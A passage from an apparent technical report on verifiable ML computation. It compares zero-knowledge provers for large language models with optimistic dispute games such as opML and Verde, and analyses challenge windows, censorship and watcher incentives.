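Proofs on CPUs have so far covered much smaller models. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, proves GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU. Solberg could not calculate a cost per token because the number of tokens is not stated.

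Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, extended DeepProve, the prover for GPT-2 and Gemma 3, to measure how a model's numerical precision affects the computation needed for a proof. Using fewer bits did not cut proving time in proportion, so a worker can't make proofs fast just by quantizing more aggressively. They also found that replacing integers with floating-point arithmetic simulated inside the proof could make proving more than 1,200 times slower.

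Solberg estimates that raising the precision of two of the inputs to attention from 8 bits to 12 would lengthen Sable's proofs by 30% at 4,096 tokens and by 68% at 16,384.

### Training

A training run repeats the forward pass many thousands of times. Each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which calculates how every weight should change, and an optimizer step, which updates the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 10,000 iterations would take about 104 days to prove.

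zkLLMPoT avoids this cost by proving something else. The trainer commits to the finished weights, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the trainer proves what loss (a measure of prediction error) the model has on them. Because the commitment comes first, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The proof covers only this forward evaluation and leaves out the backward pass, the optimizer and the training data. A client that paid for a particular training run would learn how well the resulting model does on the test, but not whether the worker carried out that run.

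Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion, all at a length of 512 tokens. They added up the times for the operations they benchmarked rather than timing a complete proof.

### Comparing the figures

| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | What the proof covers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
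| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | approximate version of the model's computation | hidden |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (0.12 billion parameters) | 16-core CPU | not stated | 21.8 s | approximate version of the model's computation | hidden |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion, 16 billion used per token) | H100 and 24 CPU cores | 24 × 1,024 | 223 s | by default, one token per request | hidden |
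| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | whole reply, including sampling and stopping | open |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B (30.5 billion, 3.3 billion used per token) | RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 84.7 s | whole reply, including sampling and stopping | open |

Solberg compares the systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve takes 0.56. By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it runs on a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores as zkLLM's A100 and a higher clock speed.

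The scale works badly for mixtures of experts because it counts only the parameters used for each token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Sable scores 3.4 to 6.3, several times worse than on the dense model. Attention takes the same amount of work however few experts are used for a token, and the prover still has to handle the commitment to all 30.5 billion weights.

It also treats every token as equally well checked. FlashProve processes 1,024 tokens per request, but by default each proof checks only one, so a 16-token reply would need 16 proofs, or about 150 seconds of GPU time in full batches. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but its test is looser than checking that each token was the most likely one. Sable's figure covers the whole reply but excludes zero-knowledge, which would add work. FlashProve's texts are also short, so attention takes little computation,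 while at 16,384 tokens it makes up about half of Sable's work.

### Proof size and checking time

Sable's proof of the running example is 134.8 MiB. More than half of that comes from the 153 positions the client opens in the codewords. The data fill about 32,600 columns, and each opened position reveals four values of four bytes in every column, which adds up to 76 MiB. Merkle paths and sum-check messages make up most of the rest. An earlier version of the proof was 360 MiB, and Solberg shrank it partly by packing the same data into fewer columns. Sable's proofs for longer texts and other models are up to 477 MiB. FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB per request, plus a 6.5 MB download for each commitment.

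Commitments based on elliptic curves instead of hashes allow much smaller proofs. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, and the proofs for 12 layers total about 83 KB. However, proving one layer of width 128, a sixth of GPT-2's width, takes 94 seconds on a CPU. Wang projects that proving full-size GPT-2 would take about 14 minutes one layer after another, or 2 minutes on 12 GPUs. A large quantum computer could also break elliptic-curve commitments, while hash-based ones should remain secure.

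Sable's client takes 18.8 seconds on one CPU core to check the proof. Compiled code accounts for 1.3 seconds, and most of the rest is Python overhead, so Solberg expects a fully compiled checker to take a few seconds. The slowest of Sable's proofs takes 56 seconds to check. FlashProve's checker takes about 21 seconds on one thread and 17 on 24, so extra threads help only a little.

The client takes 19 seconds to check a reply that took 2 seconds to compute, but it does so on a single CPU core and without the weights. Rerunning the model would take about 133 trillion multiplications. The check takes 11 million multiplications, on larger numbers, and 4.2 million evaluations of the hash function's core. On a 50-megabit connection, the download adds 23 seconds. The client has its reply after two seconds and reaches finality after a little over two minutes.

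### Recursion

A proof of 135 MiB is acceptable for an auditor but far too large for a smart contract. The worker can shrink it through recursion, which means proving that the client's checking program accepted the long proof. Since checking takes much less work than running the model, the second proof can be shorter than the first, and the worker can repeat the step. In the last round, the worker can use codewords many times longer than the data, so the client can open fewer positions.

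*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a system for neural networks that already uses recursion, which Sable does not yet do. Solberg has built the circuit for Sable's hash function. At the measured speed, the 4.2 million hash steps would take about 5.5 seconds to prove, or 6% of the main proof's time. A hash function designed for proof systems would be several times faster to prove, but using it would require the further assumption that it is secure.

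There are no circuits for the checker's other arithmetic, and no software to turn a run of the checker into input for the prover. The outer rounds, which would also add zero-knowledge, do not exist either. Each round adds a chance of error, and Sable's margin of 103 bits allows up to four rounds before the total falls below 100 bits.

### Are large models out of reach?

Papers from 2026 still describe proofs as impractical for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes them as thousands of times slower than inference and infeasible for models of that size. That slowdown was about right for zkLLM, but it overstates the overhead of Sable and FlashProve by a factor of 20 or more. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) describe an overhead of hundreds of seconds per query for billion-parameter models as prohibitive. Sable's longest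 proofs do take hundreds of seconds, but they cover 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model.

A third group, the startup Attestable, reports a similar speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company calls this an alpha result and has released nothing that would let others repeat the measurement.

Whether a proof is too expensive depends on how much the answer is worth. A 6.4-cent proof is a small expense for a smart contract that releases $10,000 based on a model's reply, but proving every message would raise a chat service's computing bill about fiftyfold.

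Text length now limits proofs more than model size does. Sable ran out of GPU memory in a test with 32,000 tokens, and FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 per request. A long contract or a coding agent's working history can easily exceed 32,000 tokens.

### Can workers with ordinary hardware take part?

The scorecard gives overhead a "no" because of a worry that only the owners of large data centres would have the resources to make proofs. Proofs of large models are indeed impractical for workers without a GPU. noze cites a 2025 preprint in which proving Llama-3 8B takes 150 seconds per token on one CPU core. At that rate, 4,096 tokens would take a week. NanoZK could not prove even one layer of width 256 on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory, and the layers of Qwen2.5-32B have a width of 5,120.

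A worker with one good GPU can take part. For the running example, Sable's prover needs up to 36.8 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of main memory. A 24-gigabyte gaming card is too small for this, but it could not hold the model's 8-bit weights either. For the mixture of experts Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPU memory use peaks at 18.1 GiB, which would fit on such a card, but the prover also needs 72 GiB of main memory, more than most gaming PCs have. Solberg measured the prover only on the 96-gigabyte card.

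Proving can take fewer GPUs than serving. The vLLM server in FlashProve's comparison ran on eight H100s, while the prover uses one. The prover starts after the reply is complete, so it can run all the tokens through one layer before loading the next from main memory. The machine needs about 290 GB of main memory according to Pogorelec and about 260 GB according to Solberg. The 4-bit weights take up 200 GB of that.

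Lost output is the heavier burden. In an hour, a worker with one RTX PRO 6000 could answer almost 2,000 requests like the running example but can prove only 39. A data centre with the same cards faces the same ratio, so proofs do not by themselves favour large owners. Owners with more memory do have an advantage, because the four-request batch that lowers the price from 6.4 to 4.4 cents needs 63.5 GiB on the GPU and 155 GiB in the host machine.

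## How an optimistic dispute is settled

A worker that relies on proofs has to make one for every answer, even those nobody doubts. Optimistic verification avoids most of this work by gathering evidence only after two parties disagree. A judge then has to find out who is wrong. The judge is usually the client or a smart contract, so it can't rerun the job.

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a scheme called refereed delegation, in which the client gives the same job to several servers. As long as at least one server is honest, the client can identify an honest one and get the correct answer.

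A program runs as a series of steps, each of which changes the state of the machine (roughly, the contents of its memory). If two parties run it from the same state and finish in different ones, they must have entered some step in the same state and left it in different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong, and the judge can find out who by redoing only that step.

Canetti and colleagues needed only a collision-resistant hash function, and they tested a prototype for ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), also has a single-round protocol that builds on the ideas behind GKR. That protocol covers a narrower class of computations, so later machine learning systems follow the many-round version.

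### A dispute over four layers

In a toy example, a network has four layers, and each does one operation on a single number. The input is 3. The worker gets layer 3 wrong, and a challenger who reruns the job reaches a different answer.

| Layer | Operation | Worker's output | Challenger's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | multiply by 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | subtract 6 | 15 | 14 |
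| 4 | double | 30 | 28 |

The worker published its answer, 30, together with a Merkle root r = h(a, b), where a covers the outputs of layers 1 and 2 and b covers those of layers 3 and 4. The challenger publishes a root of its own. The dispute then runs as Akbari Nodehi and colleagues describe:

1. Both parties reveal the two hashes under their roots. Their values of a match and their values of b differ, so they first disagree in layer 3 or layer 4.
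2. Both reveal the outputs under b. The worker has 15 and 30, the challenger has 14 and 28, so they first disagree in layer 3.
3. The judge needs the input to layer 3, which is the 20 that both parties committed to under a. One of them sends it along with the hashes that link it to the root. The judge computes 20 − 6 = 14, and the worker loses.

The judge has to check the first layer where the two parties differ. The worker's layer 4 is correct for the input it received, since twice 15 is 30, so a judge that checked only the last layer would find nothing wrong. The published roots keep both parties from changing their numbers during the dispute.

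Each round halves the part of the computation still in dispute. A computation of n steps therefore takes about log₂ n rounds, and the 64 layers of the running example would take six.

The parties don't need a tree over the whole computation to find the step they disagree on. In *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024), the challenger gives the machine's state at the midpoint, and the worker agrees or disagrees. If the worker agrees, the disputed step is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Lying about the midpoint doesn't help, because either reply leaves a shorter stretch where the parties agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one. A party that stops replying loses when its time runs out.

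The number of rounds stays manageable even for very long computations. If each of the roughly 133 trillion multiplications in the running example counted as a step, bisection would take 47 rounds. Conway and colleagues suggest that the parties send several intermediate states at once. With 15 states, each round shrinks the dispute to a sixteenth, so 12 rounds are enough. They also suggest that the judge stop early and accept a cryptographic proof of the remaining steps. If one proof could cover about a million steps, combining the two methods would reduce the number of rounds to seven.

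### Why machine learning strains the design

Refereed delegation already works at scale for ordinary programs. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) names it as the basis of Arbitrum and Optimism, two rollups, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and post the results there. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues report that more than $40 billion in assets depends on rollups, although some rollups use validity proofs instead of disputes.

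These systems run programs in a small virtual machine, which simulates a simple processor in software. A smart contract contains a copy of the machine and can execute a single instruction on it. In opML, for instance, the virtual machine has 4 gigabytes of memory, arranged as a Merkle tree with 32-byte leaves and 27 levels above them. Proving the contents of one leaf to the contract takes 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. The contract's work is therefore about the same however long the program ran.

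A language model doesn't fit in such a machine's memory. Conway and colleagues put a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters at about 26 gigabytes, and the model in the running example is more than twice that size. Running the model there would also be slow. The virtual machine cannot replay GPU programs, called kernels, which spread their work over thousands of cores, so the parties would have to rerun the entire model one instruction at a time to learn the machine's state at each midpoint. Conway and colleagues estimate that a GPU or parallel processing is tens to hundreds of times faster.

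Larger steps shift more of the computation to the judge. Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 integers inside an Ethereum contract would use more than 3 billion gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. That was far above the limit for a block when Conway and colleagues wrote their paper.

In training, the state after each step consists of all the model's weights and the optimizer's records, which can add up to many gigabytes, and a party has to hash all of it to commit to it. Rounding differences between machines would also cause disputes between honest parties, so opML and Verde both force every machine to produce identical bits. Verde does this with a library called RepOps.

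### opML: from the graph to the instruction

The blockchain company Hyper Oracle developed opML in 2023 and 2024. The system compiles the same source code twice, once into a fast version for CPUs or GPUs and once into instructions for the virtual machine. Workers normally use only the fast version. A dispute goes through two phases.

The parties first treat the model as a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix products. They bisect over the nodes until they find one where they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output. They can still use the fast version during this phase. Then they compile that node into instructions for the virtual machine and bisect over those, and the contract reruns the instruction they disagree on.

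When the dispute moves from one phase to the next, the virtual machine must start from exactly the state on which the parties agreed. That state may be too large to load, so the machine starts with only the state's Merkle root, which it uses as a key to fetch data when an instruction needs it, and drops the data afterwards. Preparing even this starting state would use too much gas in the contract, so a party prepares it and a zero-knowledge proof shows that it did so correctly. At the end, a Merkle path links the machine's output to the output that the parties disputed in the first phase.

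Suppose a model has 1,000 nodes that take a billion instructions each. Bisecting over all trillion instructions would take 40 rounds. The two phases also take 40 rounds in total, 10 and then 30, but each party runs a billion instructions in the virtual machine instead of a trillion. If the fast version is 100 times as fast, replaying the job takes about as long as running 11 nodes in the virtual machine, instead of 1,000.

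There is little evidence on how quickly disputes are settled. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* notes that the opML paper has no experimental results. *opML is All You Need*, a post by Conway and Yao on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the entire challenge took less than 20 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a PC without a GPU, and less than a minute for a small network that reads handwritten digits. Both tests ran on a local copy of Ethereum, so the times don't include delays from queued messages or deliberate stalling.

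### Verde: from the training run to the operator

Conway and colleagues sketch an extension to training in which the parties first find the iteration where they diverged. Gensyn, a company that wants to build an open market for machine learning computation, developed this idea in its Verde system. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) treats a training run as a chain of checkpoints, each holding the weights and optimizer state after one step.

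For large models, hashing takes too long for two workers to hash every checkpoint and send the judge the whole list. On an Apple M3 processor, hashing one checkpoint took Arun and colleagues less than a second for DistilBERT (66 million parameters), about 2.5 seconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. Hashing the largest of these after each of 8,000 steps would take 33 hours.

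Verde therefore uses several levels of checkpoints. With 20 per level, a dispute over a run of 8,000 steps goes as follows:

1. During the run, each worker keeps a checkpoint every 400 steps. When the final results differ, both send their 20 hashes, and the judge finds the first pair that differs.
2. Both workers rerun the 400 steps before that point and send a hash for every 20 steps.
3. Both rerun the 20 steps in dispute and send a hash for each. The judge now knows the first step on which they disagree.

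Each worker has rerun 420 steps, or 5.25% of the training. With N checkpoints per level, the share rerun is 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ and so on. Arun and colleagues put this at under 6% for 20 checkpoints and under 1.1% for 100. They chose not to bisect at each level because a list of up to 100 short hashes easily fits in one message. The dispute over 8,000 steps therefore takes three rounds instead of the 13 needed with bisection.

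In return, the workers need a lot of storage. Arun and colleagues estimate that the weights alone take up a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter Llama and a few terabytes for 100. But a worker also needs the optimizer's state to resume training, and for Adam, a widely used optimizer, this is twice as large as the weights. A full checkpoint at 32-bit precision would be about 96 gigabytes, and 20 would take up almost 2 terabytes.

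Redoing the disputed step would still require the judge to download a checkpoint and run the model forwards and backwards. Verde narrows the dispute further by writing the step as a graph that includes the backward pass and the optimizer's updates. For every node, each worker records the operator, its connections, and the hashes of all the arrays of numbers that go in and come out. The checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of these records, so a worker can't tell one story about the training run and another about the step. The judge finds the first record that differs and asks both workers to open it. What happens next depends on where the two versions differ:

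- If they show different operators or connections, the judge looks up which of them matches the client's model.
- If they show different inputs, the judge traces the input back. For a weight from the starting checkpoint, only the honest worker can supply a valid Merkle path. For an array from an earlier node, both workers already agree on that node's record, which contains the correct hash.
- If only the outputs differ, the judge gets the input arrays from the workers and redoes the operator.

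Arun and colleagues estimate that redoing one operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The largest operator in most transformers, a matrix product inside attention, can run in pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

This is easy for a laptop but not for a smart contract. In the running example, multiplying the numbers for 4,096 tokens by one 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix takes about 107 billion multiplications. At the rate Conway and colleagues give for integers, that would use more than 300 billion gas. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) accordingly describes Verde as not directly suitable for smart contracts. Gensyn's *Verde* announcement says the judge could be a smart contract or a jury of verifiers, but Arun and colleagues leave the contract to future work and note that Ethereum's virtual machine has no floating-point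 arithmetic. They also suggest dividing the disputed operator into smaller ones, as opML does in its second phase. Yao and colleagues likewise search the graph of operators, dividing it into more than two parts per round, but their scheme tolerates small rounding differences.

### Hired workers and volunteer watchers

The dispute games in opML and Verde are similar, but disputes begin differently. In opML, one worker posts an answer, and anyone who reruns the job and gets a different result may challenge it before the challenge window closes. In Verde, the client hires at least two workers for the same job and compares their answers. If the answers match, the client accepts at once, without waiting for volunteers to check them. If more than two workers disagree, the judge can resolve the dispute pair by pair, as in a tournament.

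Hiring two workers at least doubles the cost of the computation. In the running example, the second worker costs another eighth of a cent, compared with 6.4 cents for Sable's proof. RepOps also slows both workers, but Arun and colleagues expect the total to stay below ten times the cost of an ordinary run.

An opML client pays for one run, but more than one may take place. A watcher has to recompute an answer to tell whether it is wrong, so if every answer is checked, every job runs at least twice. The scorecard's "yes" for low overhead covers the worker's computation but not the watchers', which somebody also has to pay for.

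Volunteers also need access to the model and the input. A reader of Conway and Yao's post described an attack in which a worker publishes a Merkle root and a false answer but keeps the input secret. Nobody can recompute the answer to challenge it, so it becomes final when the challenge window closes. Conway and Yao replied that opML assumes the data are available to everyone, and that posting the input on the blockchain is practical when it is small. A client with a confidential prompt can't use a system that requires public inputs. Verde's client has to show the prompt only to the workers it hires, but if they collude on a wrong answer, no dispute starts.

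Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes two ways to avoid the second full run, one of which applies to text generation. A checker that has the complete reply can pass all of it through the model at once instead of token by token. If the reply in the running example were 1,000 tokens long, this single pass should take less than two seconds, compared with about 38 seconds to generate the reply.

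In the other method, which is for training, one worker does the whole run and a verifier repeats one randomly chosen interval between two checkpoints. This gives up much of the original guarantee. If the worker cheats in one of 20 intervals, the verifier checks the wrong one 19 times out of 20. Gensyn relies on a penalty far larger than the worker's pay to make cheating unprofitable. That may deter a worker who wants to save on electricity, but one who wants to plant a hidden flaw in the model might consider the penalty worth paying.

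### What Gensyn has deployed

Gensyn deployed Verde and RepOps in Judge, a system in which AI models evaluate answers. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* explains that several providers run the same evaluation and Verde finds the operation where their results diverge. A compiler may split one operation into three or merge three into one before the model runs, so Gensyn's compiler labels every operation with the part of the original model it came from. The parties can use these labels to compare their records. In the first application, language models bet on the answers to reasoning problems, and Judge decided which models had won.

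Gensyn's main network went live on 22 April 2026, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, with a prediction market called Delphi as its first application. The launch announcement, AAP's *Gensyn Launches Delphi, the AI-Powered Information Market*, said that verifiable AI models would settle the bets, but in practice this depends on the market. According to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, a market's creator can choose either a commercial cloud model, whose answer nobody else can reproduce with certainty, or an open model that runs in Gensyn's Reproducible Execution Environment, which issues a receipt with hashes of the model, the prompt and the output.

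Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the job from the receipt and compare the hashes. The documented procedure is closer to plain repetition than to refereed delegation, because it has no bisection and no judge. The doubter needs hardware that can run the full model, which can have up to 72 billion parameters in this environment. A mismatch doesn't always mean fraud, since Gensyn warns that receipts from earlier releases may fail to reproduce in the current version, 0.8.0. As with a proof, a match doesn't confirm the facts in the prompt. In Gensyn's example, the creator of a market on the oil price types in the price by hand, and the hashes can match even if that price is wrong.

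Gensyn designed Verde's first phase for disputes over training, which have not reached this stage. The company has archived the training products from its test network, and its documentation lists no official training groups in operation. The roadmap that Binance published lists auditable training among the products Gensyn still had to build, and schedules it for the third quarter of 2026. Research on the underlying method continues, and *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) won the best poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

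## Challenge windows and the incentive to check

A dispute game exposes a wrong answer only if someone starts it before the challenge window closes. The window must be long enough for a watcher to recompute the answer and get an objection to the judge. The watcher also needs a reason to spend money recomputing answers that are nearly always right.

### What sets the length of a window

A watcher with the right GPU can recompute the running example in about two seconds, but a dispute can take hours. A commenter on *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a post by L2BEAT, which monitors rollups, estimates that a dispute in Optimism's system takes about 70 moves. One move takes up to three hours and the others usually take less than five minutes each, so if the honest party makes half of the moves, it needs less than six hours.

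Most multi-round systems time disputes with a chess clock, which runs for each party only during that party's turn. A seven-day clock, rather than a six-hour one, allows for the possibility that someone will block the challenger's messages.

Attackers who control more than half of Ethereum's validators, the computers that build and approve its blocks, can keep a message off the chain indefinitely. They could post a false result to an optimistic rollup, suppress every challenge and withdraw other people's money, although they can't take money from an ordinary account because they can't forge the owner's signature. Everyone else can respond by moving to a version of the chain that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT allows seven days in total: one to detect the attack, five to agree on and launch the new version, and one to play the dispute game.

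L2BEAT has since lowered its minimum challenge window to five days for rollups that still have a council with emergency powers, because it considers the council a more likely threat than a hostile majority of validators. The *Stage 1 update* allows four days for network failures, which is eight times the length of the worst failure in Ethereum's history, and one day for bribery.

To keep a message out by bribery, an attacker has to pay block builders at least the challenger's fee in every block. Ethereum produces about 7,200 blocks a day, so an attacker with $100 billion can outbid any fee below about $14 million for a day. If a smart contract releases $10,000 based on a model's reply and the challenge window is one day, a challenger who offers $1.39 makes suppression cost more than the attacker could gain. With a ten-minute window of 50 blocks, the challenger has to offer $200.

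Partial censorship also slows disputes. If 99% of block builders leave out a challenger's messages, the challenger must allow about three hours per message to be 99.99% sure that it is included, so 35 messages take about four and a half days. Bisecting the running example down to a single multiplication takes 47 rounds, or about six days at this rate, while the seven-round version described earlier would take less than a day. However, using fewer rounds does not shorten the time needed to replace a hostile majority.

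### Windows now in use

Arbitrum's *Customizable challenge period* gives a default period of 45,818 Ethereum blocks, which it describes as about a week. At 12 seconds per block, the period is 6.4 days. L2BEAT traces the shortfall to a setting that assumed 13-second blocks. According to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, settling a disputed claim can take up to two challenge periods plus a two-day grace period, or almost 15 days in total.

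Base, another large rollup, recently cut its window from seven days to five. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* also describes a one-day path for results that have both a validity proof and a hardware attestation, which is a signature from a protected part of a chip confirming what code it ran. Services that are not rollups can have much shorter windows. Newton's *Slashing and Challenge Mechanism* gives a default of about 20 minutes for a service whose operators vouch for the results of tasks. Chronicle Labs, which supplies prices to smart contracts, has a ten-minute window, in which a watcher only has to check one signature.

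| System | What waits | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | withdrawals to Ethereum | 6.4 days, plus 40 minutes for late challenges |
| OP Mainnet (Optimism) | withdrawals to Ethereum | 7 days |
| Base | withdrawals to Ethereum | 5 days, or 1 day with both kinds of evidence |
| Newton | operators' statements about tasks | about 20 minutes by default |
| Chronicle | prices | 10 minutes |

Figures for machine learning are less certain. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) both give seven days as the typical challenge window for opML. But Conway and Yao expected less than ten minutes for their own system, possibly only seconds. They argued that a model's output needs less protection than a public ledger that holds money.

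Whether a ten-minute challenge window is long enough depends on what the output is for. A reply that releases $10,000 needs as much protection as any other payment of that size. In Conway and Yao's test, a full dispute over a 7-billion-parameter model could take 20 minutes, so a ten-minute window could only cover opening a dispute, with separate time to finish it. Even then, if 99% of block builders were censoring the challenger, the opening message would get into a block within ten minutes only about 40% of the time.

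EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* presents EigenAI as an optimistic service for language models. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) writes the length of the service's challenge window as a variable, Δ. If someone files a full challenge, a committee reruns the whole job and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. This takes one round instead of dozens, but it relies on honest parties holding at least two thirds of the verifiers' deposits.

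### Provisional answers and proved ones

A worker's reply is provisional at first. If the worker relies on a proof, the reply becomes final once the client has received and checked the proof, while under optimistic verification it becomes final when the challenge window closes.

Anyone who can rerun the computation doesn't have to wait for the challenge window to end. According to Optimism's *Transaction finality on OP Mainnet*, transactions on that rollup become final in 15 to 30 minutes, and only withdrawals to Ethereum take seven days. A person with a suitable computer can work out the result of a withdrawal from the published transactions, but a contract on Ethereum can't. A client that outsourced a model because it lacked the hardware can't rerun the computation either, so it has to wait.

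A third party can also take over the wait, as some firms do by paying out rollup withdrawals at once and collecting the money when the window closes. Base shortened its window partly to free these firms' capital sooner. At an interest rate of 5% a year, advancing $10,000 for a week costs about $9.60, while Sable's proof of the running example costs 6.4 cents.

Conway and colleagues argued that optimistic verification could finalise an answer sooner than a proof if proving took longer than the challenge window. They cited a language model with one million parameters, for which proving took about 80 minutes. Sable now gives the client a final answer from a model 32,000 times as large in a little over two minutes, more than 3,000 times as fast as with Base's five-day window. Sable would also beat a ten-minute window, since proving, downloading and checking would take about nine minutes in total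 even for 16,384 tokens.

The argument still holds for jobs that are too big for today's provers, such as texts of 32,000 tokens or long training runs. Smart contracts also can't benefit from Sable's speed yet, because its proofs are too large for them.

Rollup operators are nevertheless moving towards proofs. The Defiant's *Optimism Taps Succinct to Enable Instant Withdrawals* reports that Optimism plans to offer proofs, and L2BEAT urges every optimistic rollup to consider doing the same. Base still waits a day even when it has both a proof and an attestation, so that there is time to dispute a false result if the proof software has a bug.

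### The verifier's dilemma

If workers never cheat, watchers waste their money by checking. If watchers therefore stop, cheating pays. Conway and colleagues analyse this as a game between one worker and one watcher, with five amounts:

- C is the cost of running the job, which is the same for both.
- S is the worker's deposit, which it loses if the watcher catches it cheating.
- B is the worker's gain from a wrong answer that stands.
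- R is the watcher's reward for catching a wrong answer.
- L is the watcher's loss if a wrong answer stands.

| | Worker cheats | Worker is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher checks | watcher gets R − C, worker gets −S | watcher gets −C, worker gets −C |
| Watcher doesn't check | watcher gets −L, worker gets B | watcher gets 0, worker gets −C |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. A watcher who always checks makes the worker honest, and then has no reason to check. The only equilibrium is for both to act at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let p be the probability that the worker cheats. The watcher is indifferent when checking and not checking pay the same:

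pR − C = −pL, so p = C/(R + L).

Let q be the probability that the watcher checks. The worker is indifferent when

−qS + (1 − q)B = −C, so q = (B + C)/(B + S).

The theorem in the opML paper has R + S in the last denominator, but the equations in its proof give B + S.

Suppose C is an eighth of a cent, as in the running example, S is $10, R is $5, and B and L are $1 each. The worker then cheats on one job in 4,800, and the watcher checks about 9.1% of jobs. In a million jobs, the worker gives about 208 wrong answers, and 189 of them become final. The misprint would put the checking rate at 6.7%. Cheating would then earn the worker an average of 27 cents per job, so it would cheat every time.

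A larger deposit does not reduce cheating in this model, because p does not depend on S. If the deposit rises to $100, the watcher checks only 1% of jobs, the worker cheats as often as before, and 206 of the 208 wrong answers stand. A larger reward does reduce cheating, and if R rises to $50 along with the deposit, the worker cheats on only one job in 40,800. A designer who raises the deposit should therefore give part of it to whoever catches the fraud.

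The dilemma also weakens opML's main security argument, which depends on at least one honest party checking each answer. Conway and colleagues calculate that if each of ten watchers is malicious with probability one half, at least one is honest 99.9% of the time. They assume that every watcher who isn't malicious checks, but in the example a rational watcher skips about ten jobs out of eleven. With several watchers, each can also hope that another will check.

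Larin and colleagues write that ORA, a company that runs an opML service, has processed millions of requests without a successful attack. This record does not rule out undetected attacks, because a wrong answer would go unnoticed if nobody recomputed it.

### Making watchers prove that they checked

Conway and colleagues propose a remedy called the attention challenge, which occasionally requires a watcher to respond and penalises it if it doesn't. Only a watcher that has computed the answer can tell when it has to respond.

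1. The worker computes the answer but publishes only a hash of the answer combined with its own address on the blockchain.
2. Each watcher computes the answer and hashes it with the watcher's own address. If the result, read as a number, falls below a set threshold, the watcher must respond within a set time. The threshold determines the probability p of this happening.
3. The worker reveals the answer, and anyone can dispute it as usual.
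4. If the answer stands, the worker can report any watcher who should have responded and didn't, or who responded incorrectly. The watcher loses a penalty G. Half of it goes to the worker, and the system destroys the rest, so a worker and a watcher can't simply pass the whole penalty between them.

A watcher who skips the computation now expects to lose p·G on every job, even if the worker never cheats. Checking is therefore always better if p·G > C. Once watchers always check, a worker loses its deposit whenever it cheats, so it stays honest.

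The paper's example does not quite meet this condition. It sets C at $0.001, G at $1 and p at 0.1%, so p·G exactly equals C. If the worker is honest, a lazy watcher does as well as a diligent one. Conway and colleagues chose the cheapest values for which p·G equals C, counting the interest on the watcher's deposit and the fees for responding, which total $0.002 per job. Doubling G would easily satisfy the condition and raise the total to $0.003, three times the cost of running the job.

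The scheme has other limits. It works only on registered watchers who have put down a deposit, since nobody can fine an anonymous volunteer for staying silent. One watcher can also compute the answer and share it with the rest. If the hash covers only the final answer, that answer must be hard to guess. When a model settles a bet with "yes" or "no", a lazy watcher can hash both words with its address. With p at 0.1%, there is a 99.8% chance that neither hash falls below the threshold, in which case the watcher can skip the job without risk. Hashing the intermediate results along with the answer would prevent this.

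### Random audits and the size of deposits

Voluntary watchers earn money only when they find fraud, so they earn nothing when all workers are honest. Yao and colleagues add random audits, which users pay for through their fees. For each answer, a coordinator (a smart contract in their prototype) may pick a committee to check it, and volunteers can still challenge answers that aren't audited. If audits and challenges together cover 5% of answers and miss 0.1% of the fraud among them, the system catches 4.995% of fraudulent answers.

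The penalty, and therefore the worker's deposit, has to meet three conditions. Here they are with numbers for the running example, assuming a total detection rate of about 5%, no false alarms, and a penalty split evenly between challengers and committees:

- It must outweigh what the worker saves by cheating. A smaller model that costs a quarter as much to run saves about 0.09 cents, and dividing this by the detection rate gives 1.9 cents.
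- It must cover a successful challenger's costs. If recomputing the job and sending the messages costs $1, the penalty has to be more than $2.
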